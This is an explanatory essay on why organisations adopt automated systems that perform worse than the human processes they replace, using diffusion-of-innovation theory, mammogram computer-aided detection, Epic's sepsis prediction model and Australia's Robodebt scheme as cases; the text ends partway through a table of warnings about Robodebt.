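# Why organisations adopt AI systems that underperform the human processes they replace

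## What it means to adopt a worse system, and why research on innovation long overlooked it

Organisations have been handing human work to software for decades. Programs now read medical scans, work out who owes money to a welfare agency, answer customers' questions and write code. Organisations usually switch because they hope the software will do the job better, or about as well for less money. Sometimes it does the job worse than the people it replaced, and the organisation uses it anyway, in some cases for years.

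The incumbent process is the people, rules and checks that did the work before the new system arrived. A system underperforms if it produces worse results than the incumbent process on a stated measure, such as errors, time or harm. This definition excludes price because a worse system can still be a good buy if it is cheap enough. Premature automation means removing or shrinking the incumbent process before anyone has shown that the new system can match it, even if the system later turns out to do so.

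A system that performs poorly at first may still prove better, because adoption sometimes follows a J-curve, where performance drops and later rises above its old level. Many organisations also make the opposite mistake and keep a poor human process when something better is available. Since at least the 1940s, scholars have studied how new tools and practices spread, mostly assuming that the new thing was an improvement. They learned much more about why people adopt things than about what happens when the new thing is worse.

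### Worse at what

"Worse" can mean at least four things, and a system can be worse in one way while being better in another.

The plainest is average quality. Give the staff and the software the same thousand cases, count the wrong answers, compare.

Average error rates can hide the errors that matter most, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff get 2% of cases wrong and each mistake costs $200. Their expected loss is $4 a case. A program has half the error rate, at the same cost per mistake, but in one case in 10,000 it also does something that costs $100,000. Its expected loss is $2 plus $10, or three times that of the staff. A trial of 500 cases would have about a 95% chance of including none of these $100,000 losses.

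An externalised cost is a loss caused by a system that falls on someone other than the organisation that chose it. If a benefits office wrongly stops a payment, for example, the office saves money while the claimant misses the rent, so the program may look excellent in the office's own figures.

One can also compare total costs, adding the running cost to the cost of errors, whoever bears it. On this measure, a system that makes more errors can still be better if the errors cost little and the savings are large.

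A claim that a system is worse means little without a stated measure. Two people can disagree about whether a program is worse, and both be right, if one is counting errors and the other is counting dollars.

### When a worse system pays

A simple rule covers much of this. An organisation gains from switching if its saving per case exceeds the extra loss from errors multiplied by the share of that loss it bears:

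saving per case > (new error rate − old error rate) × cost of an error × share borne

In a hypothetical example, staff cost $6 a case and get 2% of cases wrong, while software costs $1 a case and gets 6% wrong. Each error costs $200, counting the losses to everyone affected. Switching to the software saves $5 a case but adds an average of $8 in error costs (four percentage points times $200), for a net loss of $3 a case.

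Whether the organisation should care depends on how much of the $8 comes back to it.

| Share of the extra loss the organisation bears | Its own gain per case | Extra loss to others per case | Net effect per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −$3 | $0 | −$3 |
| 62.5% | $0 | $3 | −$3 |
| 25% | +$3 | $6 | −$3 |
| 0% | +$5 | $8 | −$3 |

The break-even share is 5 divided by 8, or 62.5%. Any organisation that bears less than that share of the loss makes money by adopting the worse system. At 100,000 cases a year, one that bears a quarter of the loss gains $300,000 while other people lose $600,000. The organisation in this example knows the error rates and does the sums correctly before it buys the software.

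If an error costs $100 instead of $200, the extra loss falls to $4, below the $5 saving, and the switch creates $1 of value per case. The software is then a sound purchase, even though it still makes three times as many errors as the staff did. The switch breaks even when an error costs $125. The people affected by the errors may still lose out unless somebody compensates them.

The rule leaves out the costs of switching and of switching back. It also treats errors as independent, although a program can repeat the same mistake across thousands of cases before anyone notices. The share of the loss the organisation will bear is a guess, since a court or regulator can push the loss back onto it years later. Economists use the term "so-so technology" for automation that is just good enough to displace workers but too weak to raise productivity much. That is a related problem, but it can arise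 without an increase in errors.

The rule's biggest omission is that it takes the numbers as known. Suppose the buyer in the first example believes that the software gets 4% of cases wrong, when the true figure is 6%. The expected extra loss is then $4 a case, so the switch looks like a gain of $1 a case even to an organisation that will pay for every error itself. It will actually lose $3 a case. An organisation can therefore adopt a value-destroying system either because it misjudges the system's performance or because it does not bear the full losses. Better testing helps with the first problem, but not when the organisation already knows the error rate and others pay for the errors.

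### Perceived advantage

The standard account of how innovations spread is *Diffusion of Innovations*, by the American communication scholar Everett Rogers (1983). He defined diffusion as the process by which an innovation travels through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system, and identified five attributes of an innovation that affect how fast it spreads. Relative advantage is how much better than the existing practice people believe the innovation to be. Compatibility is its fit with their values, past experience and needs. Complexity, which slows adoption, is how hard it seems to understand and use. Trialability is whether they can try it on a small scale first, as every Iowa farmer in a study of hybrid seed corn did. Observability is how easily others can see the results.

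All five of Rogers's attributes concern how people perceive an innovation. He argued that the speed of adoption depends much more on perceived advantage than on "objective" advantage. He found that most people judge an innovation by the opinion of someone like themselves who has already adopted it, rather than by scientific studies of its consequences. The attributes therefore predict how quickly an innovation will spread, but not whether people should adopt it.

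An innovation's perceived advantage can differ from its real advantage for several reasons, including status and timing. Some American farmers bought navy-blue Harvestore silos as status symbols. The silos cost $30,000 to $70,000 and were easily visible from the road, although most agricultural experts recommended something cheaper. Rogers observed that preventive innovations, such as seat belts, insurance and vaccination, spread especially slowly because their benefit is that something bad doesn't happen at some unknown later date. Human checking probably has the same disadvantage when organisations consider cutting it, because the checkers' wages appear in this year's budget but the mistakes they would have caught aren't recorded anywhere.

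Researchers disputed how far perception outweighs profit. The economist Zvi Griliches found that profitability explained about 30% of the variation in the adoption of hybrid corn, and argued that in the long run the sociological variables cancel out and the economic ones decide. Rogers called it "ridiculous" to treat economic factors as the only predictors, and pointed to evidence that farmers responded to profitability and observability together. A later reanalysis of the corn data treated profitability and compatibility as complements, which seems about right, though it leaves plenty of room for error in any particular purchase. Rogers also admitted that most of the sociological studies measured people's perceptions after they had adopted, which is a weakness because people have reasons to think well of something they have already bought.

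The best-known part of the theory sorts adopters by when they move. The first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% are early adopters, then come an early majority and a late majority of 34% each, and the last 16% are laggards. These percentages are a convention, since Rogers got them by cutting a bell curve at its standard deviations. Innovators tolerate risk and have enough money to absorb a failure. Early adopters are the people whose opinion others seek. The late majority moves under pressure from peers, and often out of economic necessity. So the organisations best able to survive a bad system tend to try it first, and organisations less able to survive it follow them. If the followers copy earlier adopters and ignore their own evidence, economists call the result an informational cascade. Rogers estimated that adoption is probably impossible to stop once it passes 20% or 25%.

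Early adopters of a new technology can earn much more from it than later adopters. The Iowa farmers who took up hybrid corn in the late 1920s earned almost $2,500 more from it than those who waited until 1940 or 1941, partly because they sold their corn at higher prices before everyone else's yields rose, and partly because they already had bigger farms. Early adopters can also pay much more for the same thing. The first people to buy a pocket calculator, in September 1971, paid $249 for a machine that could add, subtract, multiply and divide. Ten years later, a calculator with those four functions cost less than $10.

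All this is harder to apply to organisations. A farmer who bought bad seed had to live on the harvest, but in a hospital or a bank, the person who approves a system, the person who works with it and the person it makes a mistake about are usually three different people.

### The pro-innovation bias

By 1983 there were more than 3,000 publications on the diffusion of innovations. Rogers, who had helped build the field, thought they shared a serious fault, which he called the pro-innovation bias. Researchers assumed, usually without saying so, that an innovation is good for those who adopt it and should spread quickly and to everyone. They paid much less attention to people who refused an innovation or later dropped it.

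He traced this partly to the field's early studies of hybrid corn, which was profitable for the farmers who planted it. Researchers came to expect the same of innovations that were far less beneficial. Agencies whose job was to promote innovations also paid for much of the research. Finally, innovations that spread were easier to study than those that failed, because they had many adopters to interview.

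The bias shows most clearly in how rarely researchers studied the consequences of innovations. A 1968 review found that only 38 of nearly 1,500 diffusion reports, about 2.5%, did so, and Rogers thought the imbalance had barely changed by the time he wrote. Consequences take years to unfold, and the field's usual method, a single survey, can't track them. In *Challenging the Innovation Paradigm*, Gripenberg, Sveiby and Segercrantz (2012) later searched a large database for articles with "innovation" in the title that studied undesirable consequences. They found only 26, about one in a thousand, and describe that proportion as unchanged since the 1960s. The comparison is shaky, because they attribute to Rogers a figure of 0.2%, which doesn't match his own count, and because he counted studies of any consequences while they counted only studies of undesirable ones.

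Rogers used infant formula to show what the assumption can hide. Multinational companies advertised bottle feeding to poor mothers in Latin America, Africa and Asia as the modern way to raise a healthy child, and in many countries its use rose from 5% of babies to more than half. Bottle feeding works with clean water and enough money, but many of these families had neither. Powdered milk could take a third of their income, so they watered it down, often with polluted water and in bottles they couldn't sterilise. Their babies fell ill with diarrhoea, the leading cause of infant death in many of those countries. Measured by its rate of adoption, bottle feeding was a great success. The product was much the same everywhere, but whether it was better or worse than breast feeding depended on the household.

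Rogers also used the term "overadoption" for cases where someone adopts an innovation that experts think they should reject. His main example, the CAT scanner, shows how hard that judgement is to make. The number of scanners in the United States rose from 6 in 1973 to 1,471 in 1980, at over half a million dollars each. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment complained that this had happened "without formal and detailed proof of their safety and efficacy". Hospitals bought some of them for prestige, and federal health programmes covered much of the cost. Yet the scanner was a major improvement on ordinary X-rays, and in 1981 a conference at the National Institutes of Health noted that some big-city hospitals still didn't have one. Adopting an innovation before it is proven is risky, but that doesn't mean the innovation is bad.

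Most of his proposed remedies were changes in method: studying innovations that failed alongside those that spread, asking people why they adopted, and collecting data while the innovation was still spreading. He had tried the last of these, but the agency promoting the innovation read his early results and changed its campaign, which altered the process he was studying.

### Abrahamson's four perspectives

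In *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, Eric Abrahamson (1991) asked the neglected question of when and how technically inefficient innovations spread, and when and how organisations reject efficient ones.

Abrahamson started from the dominant view in the field, which he called efficient choice. It assumes that organisations choose freely, and that they know fairly well both what they want and how well the innovation will deliver it. If both assumptions hold, a bad innovation shouldn't spread far. Abrahamson arrived at the other three perspectives by relaxing these assumptions.

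In the forced-selection perspective, organisations don't choose freely, because a powerful outside body, such as a government, imposes the innovation. It may suit that body but not the organisation that has to use it. The fad and fashion perspectives assume that organisations choose freely but can't tell what works, so they look at what others are doing. In a fad, they copy one another, because a rival that has adopted the innovation might know something, or because being the last without it looks bad. In a fashion, they copy outsiders whose work is spreading new ideas, such as consulting firms, management gurus, the business press and business schools.

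These explanations predict different evidence. Under efficient choice, organisations should adopt systems with good measured results and drop those that disappoint. Under forced selection, there should be an order or a mandate. In a fad, organisations should adopt what their competitors adopt, and in a fashion, they should adopt what consultants and magazines promote. Real cases will often involve more than one of these.

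The constructed example above doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The organisation chooses freely and has accurate figures, so the scheme classes its decision as efficient choice. The decision is efficient for the organisation, but the system it adopts destroys value overall. Externalised cost therefore has to be added to the four perspectives as a separate explanation, one that requires neither coercion nor imitation.

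Fashion is the first explanation people give when a new technology disappoints, and the most tempting to overuse. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, used the example of quality circles, groups of workers who meet to discuss how to improve a product. By one estimate, 90% of the 500 largest American companies adopted them in the early 1980s. A later survey found that more than 80% of the adopters among those companies had dropped them by 1987. Abrahamson attributed such waves to the expectation that managers use the most efficient methods and keep improving them. Where efficiency is hard to measure, managers can appear to do both by adopting whatever currently counts as advanced.

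But he had also changed his mind about why managers follow fashions. In 1991 he had treated the demand for management fashions as a matter of collective taste, like the demand for clothes. By 1996 he thought that managers were also trying to solve real problems, and that following a fashion could be a way of learning. Aksom (2022), in *Reconciling conflicting predictions about transience and persistence of management concepts*, cautions that calling a practice a fashion doesn't imply that it fails to work, and that it can settle into everyday use after the magazines lose interest. Hype around a technology is therefore weak evidence of whether it is good or bad.

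An innovation can also start out efficient and become inefficient as it spreads. O'Neill, Pouder and Buchholtz (1998), in *Patterns in the Diffusion of Strategies Across Organizations*, build on an older argument that early adopters want better performance, while later ones, past some threshold, want to look legitimate. The later adopters often work in a different setting from the one where the innovation succeeded, and don't notice the difference. Some adopt because they fear a competitor will make it work, and they judge that being left behind would be worse than buying something useless. That can be reasonable for each company even if it is wasteful for the industry as a whole.

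The same innovation therefore helps some adopters and harms others. O'Neill and colleagues were most interested in cases where failures outnumber successes. One of their examples was corporate downsizing, which companies kept trying even though it hadn't worked in most of the companies that tried it. They warn that averaging over all adopters can mislead in such cases, because managers need to know the conditions under which an innovation helps or hurts a company.

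## Medical detection software: mammogram marking and sepsis alerts

Two well-studied cases from American medicine are software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms and software that warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Clinics and hospitals added these tools to work that clinicians kept doing, so neither tool replaced anyone. The incumbent process is therefore clinicians working without the tool, and the comparison is with clinicians using it. Accuracy tests of the software alone can't settle that comparison, because clinicians may ignore correct warnings or trust false ones.

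### How mammogram marking spread

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman with no symptoms. With computer-aided detection, or CAD, a program analysed the image and marked areas that might be abnormal. The radiologist then decided whether any needed a closer look. CAD was meant to catch subtle cancers that the radiologist would otherwise have missed.

Most of the marks were false. Kaiser Permanente Washington, whose researchers worked on one of the main studies, put the number of false marks at about three per test. Even on the most optimistic estimates, CAD found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists had to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

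The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, approved CAD for mammography in 1998, after promising results on test sets of mammograms. In 2001 radiologists still used it to read less than 5% of American screening mammograms. That year Congress required Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to pay for CAD, and a higher payment followed in 2002. Among older women, use rose from 3.6% of mammograms in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006, according to Yee, in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*. By 2008 it had reached 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

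*CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) summarises an editorial in which Donald Berry of the MD Anderson Cancer Center gave several reasons why computer-aided detection (CAD) became so popular. Manufacturers built CAD into the digital mammography machines that clinics were buying anyway. Medicare paid $16.50 for each use in 2008. Radiologists found the marks comforting, and could point to them, or to their absence, if a patient sued.

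Medicare paid this money whether or not the software helped. A clinic that read 10,000 Medicare mammograms a year could bill $165,000 for CAD, before the cost of the software. A false alarm cost the clinic little. The woman had the worry and the extra visit, her insurer paid for the extra tests, and the clinic may even have earned money by doing them. This is the externalised cost from the earlier worked example, except that here the "saving" also came from an outside payer.

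The timing is good evidence that payment mattered, since an approved product went mostly unused for three years and then spread quickly. But the timing can't show how much of the increase was due to the money alone, because digital machines were spreading in the same years and radiologists feared missing a cancer. Some clinics may also have taken Medicare's decision to pay as a sign that the software worked.

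### What the mammogram studies compared

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist clears.

In 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities started using CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare the same facilities before and after. An editorial quoted in MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* called the study the most comprehensive analysis of CAD in breast screening to date.

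In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman, Wellman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. They compared readings made with computer-aided detection (CAD) to those made without it, and looked separately at 107 radiologists who had worked both ways.

| Comparison | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
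|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton, seven facilities before and after adoption | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Lehman and colleagues, the 107 who read both ways | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

Fenton's clearest result was the fall in specificity, which meant three more false alarms for every 100 healthy women. Biopsies rose by a fifth. The apparent gain in sensitivity could have been chance, because it rested on only 156 cancers in the period with CAD. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed after CAD was introduced, from 4.15 to 4.20. In a release on the study, the National Cancer Institute gave the researchers' estimate that for each extra cancer CAD found, clinics would wrongly recall 156 women and perform 14 unnecessary biopsies.

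A before-and-after comparison holds the facility constant, but other things can change in the meantime. The seven adopters had started with fewer false alarms than the other facilities, so some of the rise could have been a drift back towards the average. But they ended up with more false alarms than the facilities that never adopted. The radiologists' inexperience with the software could also have affected the results. Leaving out the first three months at each facility made little difference, although the facilities had used CAD for only 18 months on average. All seven used the same early product, made by R2 Technology. One of the study's researchers owned shares in that company, so any financial bias would probably have favoured CAD.

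Fenton's team repeated the analysis with 90 facilities and data up to 2006. Yee reported in 2011 that the false-positive rate typically rose from 8% to 9% with CAD, and that doctors found no more cancers. A third study, of women aged 67 to 89, had slightly more favourable results. In facilities with CAD, doctors diagnosed more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts, and the odds that an invasive cancer was at an advanced stage were 8% lower. CAD may have caught some cancers earlier, but it may also have led to more treatment of growths that would never have harmed women of that age, a concern Fenton raised, according to Yee.

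Lehman and colleagues addressed several of the older objections. They studied only digital mammograms, and excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the results. In the full comparison, sensitivity was 85.3% with the software (95% confidence interval 83.6% to 86.9%) and 87.3% without it (84.5% to 89.7%), and the adjusted difference wasn't statistically significant. Radiologists found about 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. These results show no sign of a benefit, but they don't establish harm. The comparison was also between different doctors and different patients. Non-Hispanic white women accounted for 83% of the mammograms read with CAD and 49% of those read without it. The researchers adjusted for age and other characteristics of the women, but not for the radiologists' experience.

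Comparing the same radiologists with and without CAD removes that last problem, and the result was worse for CAD. The odds that a radiologist caught a cancer were about half as high with the software as without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Lehman thought that radiologists might be relying on the marks too much and ignoring suspicious spots that CAD had left unmarked. An earlier laboratory study supports this. Radiologists in that study were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD hadn't marked it.

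However, the six-point gap is uncertain. These 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the cancer rate across all the study's unassisted mammograms, that would include roughly 225 cancers, so the gap amounts to about 14 cancers. The radiologists often worked with CAD at one site and without it at another, where the patients may have differed, and clinics may have used CAD more on difficult cases. The researchers urged caution about this subgroup.

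The studies also disagree about what went wrong. Fenton's early adopters raised more false alarms, while the later radiologists raised no more than usual and may have missed more cancers. This may be because radiologists followed the marks at first and later learned to discount them. If so, the software did most of its measurable damage early on, and providers then kept paying for it out of habit. There is moderate evidence that CAD made screening worse, and much stronger evidence that it failed to deliver the improvement meant to justify its price.

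CAD looks better against a different incumbent process. In some screening programmes two people read every mammogram. A large European randomised trial compared that arrangement with a single reader using CAD, and Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, concluded that the single reader with CAD could be an alternative. Software that adds nothing to one reader's accuracy in American clinics might still save another country the cost of a second reader. (Newer mammography AI is a different technology, which researchers have tested in randomised trials of its own.)

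By 2015 Medicare's payment for CAD had fallen to about $7 a mammogram, while many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues put the national cost at over $400 million a year. That total must already include higher private payments, because at $7 each the roughly 26 million screening mammograms read with CAD would cost about $180 million. Co-author Diana Miglioretti called the total a gross underestimate because it assumed Medicare's price throughout, but that reason can't be right. An editorial published with the study urged Medicare to stop paying. From 2017 Medicare included CAD in the mammogram fee instead of paying for it separately.

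### How the sepsis model reached hospitals

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, and hospitals have good reason to want a warning system.

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems use, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic built its first sepsis model from about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model was a formula that weighted each item in a patient's record and added up the results. It produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. If the score passed a threshold the hospital had chosen, staff received an alert and decided what to do.

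The formula used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, which is a problem for an early warning system because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Part of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis therefore came from the doctor's own judgement.

Epic's sepsis model came with its record software at no extra charge. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals used it. University of Michigan researchers, quoted in the American Council on Science and Health's *A.I. Systems Diagnosing Sepsis*, attributed this to easy integration with the records and loose federal regulation. A hospital that wanted a competing model would have had to find it, connect it to Epic's records and probably pay for it.

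Some hospitals also received money for using prediction software. The news outlet STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The payments were part of an "honor roll" programme, begun in 2017, that rewarded hospitals for adopting prediction models and making other upgrades. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary. To qualify, a hospital needed a sepsis prediction model, which could be Epic's, another vendor's or one built in-house.

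That reply matters, but the free model already in the record system was the easiest way to qualify. As with CAD, payment depended on use, not on patient outcomes, although here the seller paid. Nobody seems to have measured how many hospitals would have declined the model without the incentive.

### The Michigan validation and Epic's reply

In 2021 the Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They applied the model to 38,455 past hospital stays at their health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

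The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's documents and other vendor-reported data gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

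At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model did flag 183 sepsis patients whom clinicians hadn't treated promptly and who might have benefited from an earlier warning, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. In a statement printed in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it also counted the 183 patients in the model's favour, since staff might otherwise have missed them. That point is fair, but the objection about the threshold is weaker. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even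 more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The change couldn't have affected the AUC, which covers every possible threshold.

A better explanation for the gap is that the two sides measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it used a definition that was imprecise and of little clinical use. The timing of the scores also matters. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* describes a later Michigan study in which accuracy fell from 87% to 62% when the researchers excluded scores produced after patients already met the criteria for sepsis.

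None of this shows that patients fared worse in hospitals that used the model. The 2021 study tested predictions on old records and didn't compare care with and without alerts. Physicians at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, made that comparison in a randomised trial in their emergency department. MetroHealth reported that where staff could see the warnings, patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. That trial is better evidence about patients than any AUC. Epic has also cited a 22% fall in sepsis deaths at one health system, Prisma Health, and a 7% fall at Yale, but those figures are hard to interpret without knowing what else the hospitals changed.

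A mediocre predictor can help if its alerts prompt staff to recheck a patient at the right moment, but it can do harm if staff already get too many alerts. So although the first sepsis model was much less accurate than advertised, whether it underperformed the existing process probably varied by hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a study of nine hospitals found the model less accurate where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

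### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model to customers in August 2022. It had started work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, so the study can't have prompted it. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had switched to Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). The new model also uses a different method, combining many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients.

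Epic's updated sepsis model is clearly better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, including Michigan and MetroHealth. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and was higher at every site. This time, the results supported Epic's own figures for the new model, 0.83 to 0.86.

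Most of the alerts are still false. When the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. If every score over the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a setting copied from one hospital could perform very differently at another. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour of a stay without a blood count, which ruled out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

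All four health systems had tuned the model before using it, and all had previously used the old version. The study is therefore good evidence that the new software performs better than the old version, but it wasn't designed to test whether either one saves lives.

### Accuracy figures that buyers can't check

Epic denied that its first model was secret. It told Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see the full formula and that customers could look up accuracy measurements on its website. But the formula doesn't show how often the model will be right about a particular hospital's patients. To find out, a hospital needs thousands of past cases, an agreed definition of sepsis and analysts with time to do the work. Michigan had all of these, but many smaller hospitals don't and have to rely on the seller's accuracy figure or go without one.

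That figure can mislead even when it's accurate. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the revised model silently on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, without tuning it to local patients. They calculated its AUC in two ways and got 0.86 and 0.62.

The higher number comes from the usual method, which gives each patient one score. For a patient who develops sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and any earlier false alarms are ignored. For everyone else, it is the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, compared with almost a week for those with it, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. The lower number comes from checking repeatedly during the stay whether the latest scores were followed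 by sepsis within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse sees. The first method gave 6 false alerts for every true one, and the second gave 24.

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues silenced them for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alarm could block a later, correct alert. Wong and colleagues scored individual predictions and found higher AUCs, 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, perhaps because their hospitals had tuned the model. A buyer who sees only "0.86" can't tell which of these situations to expect.

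Mammogram clinics had a similar problem, although the FDA had approved CAD and researchers had published tests of it. Those early tests measured how often the program marked known cancers on selected images, but clinics needed to know how radiologists would respond to the marks on thousands of ordinary mammograms. Fenton calculated that a proper test of sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, so no single clinic could have run one.

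As of August 2025, Epic counted 95 health care organisations using the revised sepsis model and more than 100 still using the original, three years after the better version came out. The count doesn't include their reasons for staying, but a hospital that never measured how the original model performed on its own patients may not know it has a reason to switch.

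## Automated benefit decisions: Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS

Clinicians could overrule the mammogram and sepsis software. Benefit agencies in Australia and the American state of Michigan, however, took staff out of many decisions and used software to conclude that people owed money or had committed fraud. Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan followed fixed rules that people had written, and did not use machine learning. They still help to explain why organisations adopt worse systems, because each agency removed a human check, made worse decisions without it, and took years to correct them.

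### What Robodebt replaced

Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, because the law based each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's earnings. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared these reports with the earnings figures that employers gave the tax office. A mismatch could mean that someone had under-reported, or that the employer had given only a yearly total, which was all the tax office required.

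Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year they chose about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department demanded money only after these steps. This description comes from an overview of the scheme by a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

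Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. The department treated the tax office figure as enough to raise a debt unless the person could disprove it. It told people to explain the mismatch on a website, and left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that they would go online. It asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. If someone didn't reply, the software estimated their fortnightly income and calculated a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.

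The department planned to review 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. That is about 289,000 for each year, or 14 times as many as its officers had been checking.

### Income averaging

The software estimated fortnightly income by spreading a person's earnings evenly over the period their employer had given, often the whole financial year. For example, someone might earn A$13,000 from July to December, lose the job, and claim benefit from January to June. They would correctly report no earnings in their 13 fortnights on benefit. The software would divide the A$13,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and assign A$500 to each, including the 13 in which they earned nothing.

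Suppose a simplified rule cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. The software would calculate an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total, even though the person owes nothing. The penalty would bring the demand to $2,860.

Suppose someone else earned the same $13,000 while on benefit, at $1,000 a fortnight, and hid all of it. Their true debt is $5,850, but averaging again gives $2,600 because the yearly total is the same. The method therefore assigns both people the same debt and undercharges the one who hid their earnings.

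Income averaging works with steady pay or exact dates from the employer, but many people on benefits have neither. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it is particularly unreliable for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

The department had reason to know this before it started. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but the department had a direct comparison with the manual process, which most hospitals using the sepsis model never had.

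### The promised savings and the missing legal advice

The government announced Robodebt in its May 2015 budget, in a package it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. Income matching accounted for most of this, with projected gross savings of $1.1 billion. The government later extended the scheme to more years, and AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* put its total intended savings at $4.7 billion.

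The Royal Commission thought the estimates rested on two mistakes. Officials had assumed that a mismatch meant an overpayment, and that the unchecked files would yield as much money as the checked ones. But officers had already picked out the 20,000 most promising files each year and had probably found most of the money.

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By March the version for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely said that the way the department assessed income wouldn't change. A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March.

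The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined six people involved in the scheme. It found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It didn't refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct.

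### Why the scheme continued

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By January 2017 newspapers were full of stories about people disputing debts, some of whom had first heard about the debt from a debt collector. One report described a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have dropped the scheme or changed it drastically at that point, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. Officials received many warnings both before and after January 2017.

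| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot don't respond, far more than planned | A manager stops a written brief on the results from going to the head of the department |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging can't prove a debt | The department doesn't appeal, and keeps averaging |
| Mid-2017 | Consultants at PricewaterhouseCoopers draft a critical report | The department never takes delivery of it |
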